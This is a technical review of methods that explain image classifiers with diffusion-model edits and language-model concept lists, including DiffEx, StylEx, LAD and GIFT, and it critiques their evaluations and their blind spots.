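DiffEx works this way. Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag present it in *Explaining in Diffusion*, and it is unrelated to the microscopy system of the same name by Bourou and colleagues. GPT-4 receives sample images from one domain, such as faces or leaves, with a prompt asking for every feature that someone could edit. It returns a hierarchy in which "face features" contains "beard", for example, and "beard" contains "goatee" and "full beard". LEDITS++, an editor that runs on the diffusion model Stable Diffusion XL, then applies an attribute $s$ to each of $N$ images. The attribute's score is the classifier's average output on the edited images:

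$$f(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C(g(x_i, s))$$

Here $g$ is the editor and $C$ is the classifier's score for the class of interest. Testing every attribute and combination would take too many edits, so DiffEx uses a beam search, which follows only the most promising branches:

1. Score the broad groups at the top of the hierarchy.
2. Keep the best $B$ groups, provided that each scores at least $\delta$.
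3. Add the finer attributes one level down and score them.
4. Keep a finer attribute only if it scores higher than its parent, then repeat at the next level.

In an invented example, four faces have an average score of 0.30 for "old" before any editing, $B$ is 2 and $\delta$ is 0.40:

| Broad group | Score | Finer attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Facial hair | 0.46 | Balbo beard 0.57, full beard 0.49, moustache 0.43 |
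| Accessories | 0.44 | Eyeglasses 0.60, hat 0.41, earrings 0.36 |
| Hair | 0.42 | Not tested |
| Makeup | 0.24 | Not tested |

The 0.60 for eyeglasses could be the average of 0.75, 0.40, 0.70 and 0.55 on the four faces. Eyeglasses and the two beards score higher than their parent groups and stay in the search. Hair passes the threshold, but two groups rank above it, so the search drops it and would miss grey hair even if grey hair would have scored 0.75. This could happen because broad groups give vague instructions, and an editor told to change "hair" might alter its length but not its colour. Makeup lowers the score, so finding its effect would take a second search for "young".

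DiffEx needs no training, and its editor can handle whole scenes as well as cropped faces. Adding a tractor made a classifier rate a place as more "rural", and adding a collar made a pet more likely to be classified as a dog. Kazimi and colleagues suggest that dogs wore collars more often than cats in the training photographs. DiffEx also tests combinations of edits. Changing the lip colour or the eye makeup alone hardly affected an age classifier, but changing both made it rate one face as much younger. The conference version of *Explaining in Diffusion* adds medical edits, such as removing ruler marks from skin photographs and pacemakers from chest X-rays.

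### Does DiffEx find more than StylEx?

Kazimi and colleagues criticise StylEx for needing a new generator for each classifier, for leaving people to label every attribute by hand, and for finding only a few attributes. Their method, DiffEx, avoids the retraining. Hand labelling is a serious burden mainly where only experts can do it.

The third criticism rests on a table that lists ten DiffEx attributes for each of six subjects. The StylEx column has between three (wild cats) and eight (faces). A blank there means only that the StylEx paper didn't mention the attribute, not that the method failed to find it. StylEx had at least 40 coordinates for cats and dogs, but the table lists six attributes. The two methods also explained different classifiers, so the counts can't show which method would find more attributes for the same classifier. The DiffEx column also lacks some StylEx findings,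 including the black tear mark on wild cats and the halos on leaves.

Ten attributes are also less informative when some have almost no effect. For leaves, the average change in the classifier's score was 0.97 for the base colour and 0.03 for the leaf's orientation. Other attributes are diagnoses, not visible properties. "Glaucoma" ranks first for retinas and "leaf disease" fifth for leaves, but learning that adding disease makes a leaf look diseased doesn't tell a developer which sign mattered. The retinal classifier, FLAIR, also uses written descriptions such as "no hemorrhages, microaneurysms, or exudates", so it's unsurprising that haemorrhages and exudates appear among the results.

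In one of the two user studies, 35 people looked at pictures of birds and chose which of four attributes had changed:

| What people saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Edited image with a Grad-CAM heat map | 53% |
| StylEx edit | 76.5% |
| DiffEx edit and the attribute's name | 88.4% |

The same people judged all three kinds of explanation, but only the DiffEx edits came with the name of the attribute they had to pick, so DiffEx's lead is weak evidence about its pictures. The 76.5% for StylEx is more useful because its edits had no label. In the other study, 50 people rated how well DiffEx's edits left everything else unchanged. The average ratings, 3.16 out of 5 for birds and 3.20 for faces, only weakly support the paper's conclusion that the edits minimised unrelated changes.

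A retraining experiment is more convincing. An age classifier correctly classified 68% of people with bangs (a fringe), and adding 100 edited images to its training data raised this to 96%. One would expect this improvement if the classifier had been wrongly using bangs as a sign of age. But adding 100 ordinary photographs of people with bangs might have helped as much.

### Properties that nobody listed

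DiffEx found the effect of the collar because collars were on GPT-4's list. It can't find a property that is missing from the list, and Kazimi and colleagues acknowledge that such omissions are most likely in specialised fields. A search of a generator's coordinates isn't limited to a list, although the generator must be able to draw the property.

The difference matters most when researchers don't know what they are looking for. A language model asked for signs of low haemoglobin would be unlikely to suggest the eyeliner that Lang and colleagues found, though it might if asked for everything visible in a photograph of an eye. However the request was worded, the model wouldn't list the changes that their experts could see but couldn't describe.

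The omission is also easy to overlook, because the ranking has a top ten even if the most important property was never listed. StylEx's flip rate helps detect such omissions, because a low rate means that other properties must matter too. A DiffEx user could run a similar check by applying the top ten attributes together and counting how many predictions flip.

A longer list would help, but GPT-4's lists already contain phrases that no editor could draw reliably, such as "sensitive skin" for faces and "high-speed" for bird wings. The search discards phrases with low scores, but a phrase can score well because the editor made some other visible change in response to it.

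Another remedy is to use the classifier's responses to choose the words. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) adjusts a text prompt until a diffusion model produces images that strongly activate the chosen class. A language model then explains the classifier's behaviour. This requires no photographs or fixed list of attributes, but it can't reveal anything the diffusion model can't draw.

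### What else does the word "beard" change?

An image-editing model prompted to add a beard may also add wrinkles, since bearded people in photographs are adults and often older. DiffEx would then attribute the effect of the wrinkles to the beard. This is the same error as naming a coordinate "glasses" when it also greys the hair, but it is less likely to be caught. An annotator who names a traversal has at least looked at the images, whereas DiffEx can produce a score for a word without anyone seeing the edit.

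Part of the problem comes from how diffusion models follow instructions. At each step, the model predicts the noise in the picture twice, once with the instruction ($\epsilon_c$) and once without it ($\epsilon_\varnothing$), and exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\varnothing + \omega\,(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing)$$

A larger $\omega$ produces a stronger edit, but if the instruction contains several attributes, $\omega$ amplifies all of them, including those that should stay the same. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) measured this on faces and medical images. On mammograms, stronger guidance for an attribute called "circle" also amplified breast density. The paper's remedy is to let the guidance strength vary between attributes. This helps with attributes the researcher has listed, but it doesn't separate a beard from wrinkles if the model's representation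 of a beard includes wrinkles.

*Instructing Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Classifier-Guided Semantic Optimization* (2025) reports that prompts with the same meaning produced clearly different images, even from the same starting noise. A classifier could therefore respond differently to images made with "beard" and "facial hair" for reasons unrelated to beards. The paper's method replaces the prompt with a list of numbers, which it optimises until an attribute classifier detects the intended change. This method avoids the choice of wording but needs a reliable classifier for each attribute, and those are scarce in medicine.

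Some researchers want an edit to change related attributes as well as the target. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) distinguishes these edits from ones that change only the target. An edit that shows how a patient might look in ten years should change everything that ageing affects, but an edit that tests whether a classifier responds to beards should change the beard and leave the skin alone. An editor built for the first purpose could give misleading results when used for the second, even if its pictures are realistic.

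A few checks would make DiffEx's results easier to trust. Researchers could try several wordings of each attribute and report the spread of scores. They could also run the editor with an instruction that should change nothing, so that any change in the score would come from the editing process. Annotators could look at a sample of the edited images and list everything that changed. This would bring back some human work, but only for the top-ranked attributes.

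### Attaching words to the classifier's own features

An explanation can start from words without editing any images. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) does this with Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), which leaves the classifier unchanged. For each class, the language model GPT-4o-mini proposes 25 phrases of two or three words, such as "pointy ears" for a cat. Filters remove generic terms, near-duplicates and phrases that contain the class name.

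LAD then works out where each concept appears in a photograph. It draws a small red circle at one of 49 points on a grid, and CLIP scores how well the circled picture matches "a photo of pointy ears". Repeating this for every point and phrase gives a table $S$, with a row for each location and a column for each concept. A second table, $A$, holds the classifier's internal values at the same locations. LAD looks for the non-negative table $W$ that best connects them:

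$$\min_{W \geq 0} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|A - S W^\top\|^2$$

Each column of $W$ is the pattern of internal values that goes with one phrase. To explain a new photograph, LAD keeps $W$ fixed and works out how much of each pattern it needs to rebuild the classifier's values at each location. This step does not use CLIP.

This resembles the regression that Schwettmann and colleagues used to find a direction for each word, but it uses CLIP's scores instead of people's descriptions. It has a similar weakness. If "pink nose" is not on the list, the regression may assign some of the nose's internal values to "whiskers", because noses and whiskers appear in the same place.

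Akash and colleagues tested how far the predictions depend on these patterns. Insertion measures how well the prediction recovers as they add the most important concepts, and deletion measures how much it suffers as they remove them. LAD had the best insertion score on everyday objects, at 0.973 compared with 0.952 for FACE, a method that finds unnamed concepts. These are the deletion scores, where higher is better:

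| Method | Everyday objects | Scenes | Retinas |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAD | 0.902 | 0.880 | 0.954 |
| FACE | 0.939 | 0.919 | 0.863 |
| CRAFT | 0.808 | 0.828 | 0.850 |
| ICE | 0.545 | 0.631 | 0.455 |

FACE's lead on objects and scenes is one measure of how much LAD loses by relying on words. FACE can use any pattern that affects the decision, including patterns that nobody could name, while LAD can use only the listed phrases. With 50 phrases instead of 25, LAD's deletion score on objects rose to 0.953. LAD leads on retinas, and Akash and colleagues attribute this to signs of disease being small and local, which makes them correspond well to named structures.

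The words also affect which patterns the method finds. When Akash and colleagues let the method learn $S$ freely instead of taking it from CLIP, the deletion score on objects fell from 0.902 to 0.507, although the rebuilt values still gave the same predictions. This is good evidence that the phrases guide the method towards patterns that matter to the classifier, but it doesn't show that each phrase is the right one, because every score in the table would stay the same if someone swapped the labels "maple neck" and "tuning pegs" on two patterns for an electric guitar.

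Unchanged predictions also don't show that the list is complete. LAD preserved the classifier's predictions just as well with ten phrases as with 100, while the deletion score rose from 0.860 to 0.956. The percentage that LAD prints beside each concept is its share in rebuilding the internal values, so a concept with a large percentage could still have little influence on the decision.

### Finding the direction first and the words afterwards

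Several recent methods use the classifier's features to choose words that explain a prediction. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2026) isolates the features behind a prediction, then matches them to phrases through CLIP. In its example, an older method that matches the whole image explains the prediction "cat" with "cushions" because there are cushions in the picture. The phrases still come from a prepared list, and the paper acknowledges that a concept missing from the list can't appear in an explanation. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026) instead starts with a phrase, turns it into a direction among the classifier's features, and measures its influence on the prediction. Neither method has to edit an image to score a phrase, so both avoid the editor's side effects. But both depend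 on an accurate match between the classifier's features and CLIP-like representations of text.

*GIFT* (Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues, 2024) uses pictures both to find an explanation and to test it. It generates counterfactual images that flip the classifier's decision, and a vision-language model describes how each differs from its original. A language model then looks for patterns across the descriptions. If a red metal ball turned brown, for example, the classifier could be detecting red things, red metal things or brown things. Comparing many descriptions can narrow down the possibilities.

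A test like DiffEx's then checks the proposed explanation by adding or removing the concept with an image editor. For a classifier that detects red metal objects, removing red objects changes the output, but adding red objects that aren't metal does not, so "red object" is only partly right. Zablocki and colleagues acknowledge that this test assumes the edits leave other concepts relatively unchanged. But errors in the edits matter less here than in DiffEx, because the concept came from images that had already changed the classifier's output.

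*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed measurements. It extends the diffusion autoencoder by Bender and Morik to search a ready-made dictionary of 6,144 directions in CLIP's representation of images. The system first uses a linear copy of the classifier to narrow these down to a few candidates. It then moves an image along each candidate, staying within the range of values found in real images. If changing the copy's answer takes a step of 2 but the range permits only 1.5, the system skips that direction for that image.

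Otherwise, a diffusion model generates the edited image, which is then passed to the real classifier. A flip counts only if the prediction changes and CLIP's representation of the new image has moved in the intended direction. These checks removed many false leads. Bender and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier of fireboats and lifeboats to rely on jets of water. For the water-jet direction, the linear copy of this classifier predicted 444 flips, of which 92 passed both checks. For a direction labelled "hertfordshire", only 4 of 309 predicted flips passed.

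For a classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars, the search ranked "bin" first, followed by "tracks" and "graffiti". Earlier researchers had reported the graffiti, but the tracks were a new finding. The labels came from CLIP-Dissect, an automatic naming tool, and pictures from before and after each edit showed that some were misleading. "Bin" changed the body of the car, which is a legitimate reason for the prediction to change. "Tracks" produced a central view down a railway line, often with no car in the picture, and the classifier classified the empty line as a freight car.

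A language model asked about freight cars would probably have listed railway tracks. An image editor would then have drawn rails under a train, and the score might not have changed much, because the classifier was responding to the view along the railway line. Starting from the latent direction allowed the word to be corrected, but a person had to look at the pictures. In this experiment, the paper's first author decided which directions were spurious.

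Bender and colleagues then retrained the classifier with edited images that changed only the tracks. Its average accuracy across the four combinations of car type and tracks rose from 96.4% to 97.2%. This is weak evidence that retraining fixed the classifier, because the test set had only 28 freight cars and 17 passenger cars with tracks, and the original classifier had misclassified only one of each. The evidence is stronger for the fireboats, where accuracy rose from 93.4% to 98.1% on images without a water jet and hardly changed on images with one.

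Finding the direction first doesn't guarantee a clean edit either. Many of the "tracks" edits redrew the whole scene, and some directions had labels too noisy to use. The results will also miss any property that none of the dictionary's 6,144 directions captures, just as DiffEx's results miss any word that isn't on its list.
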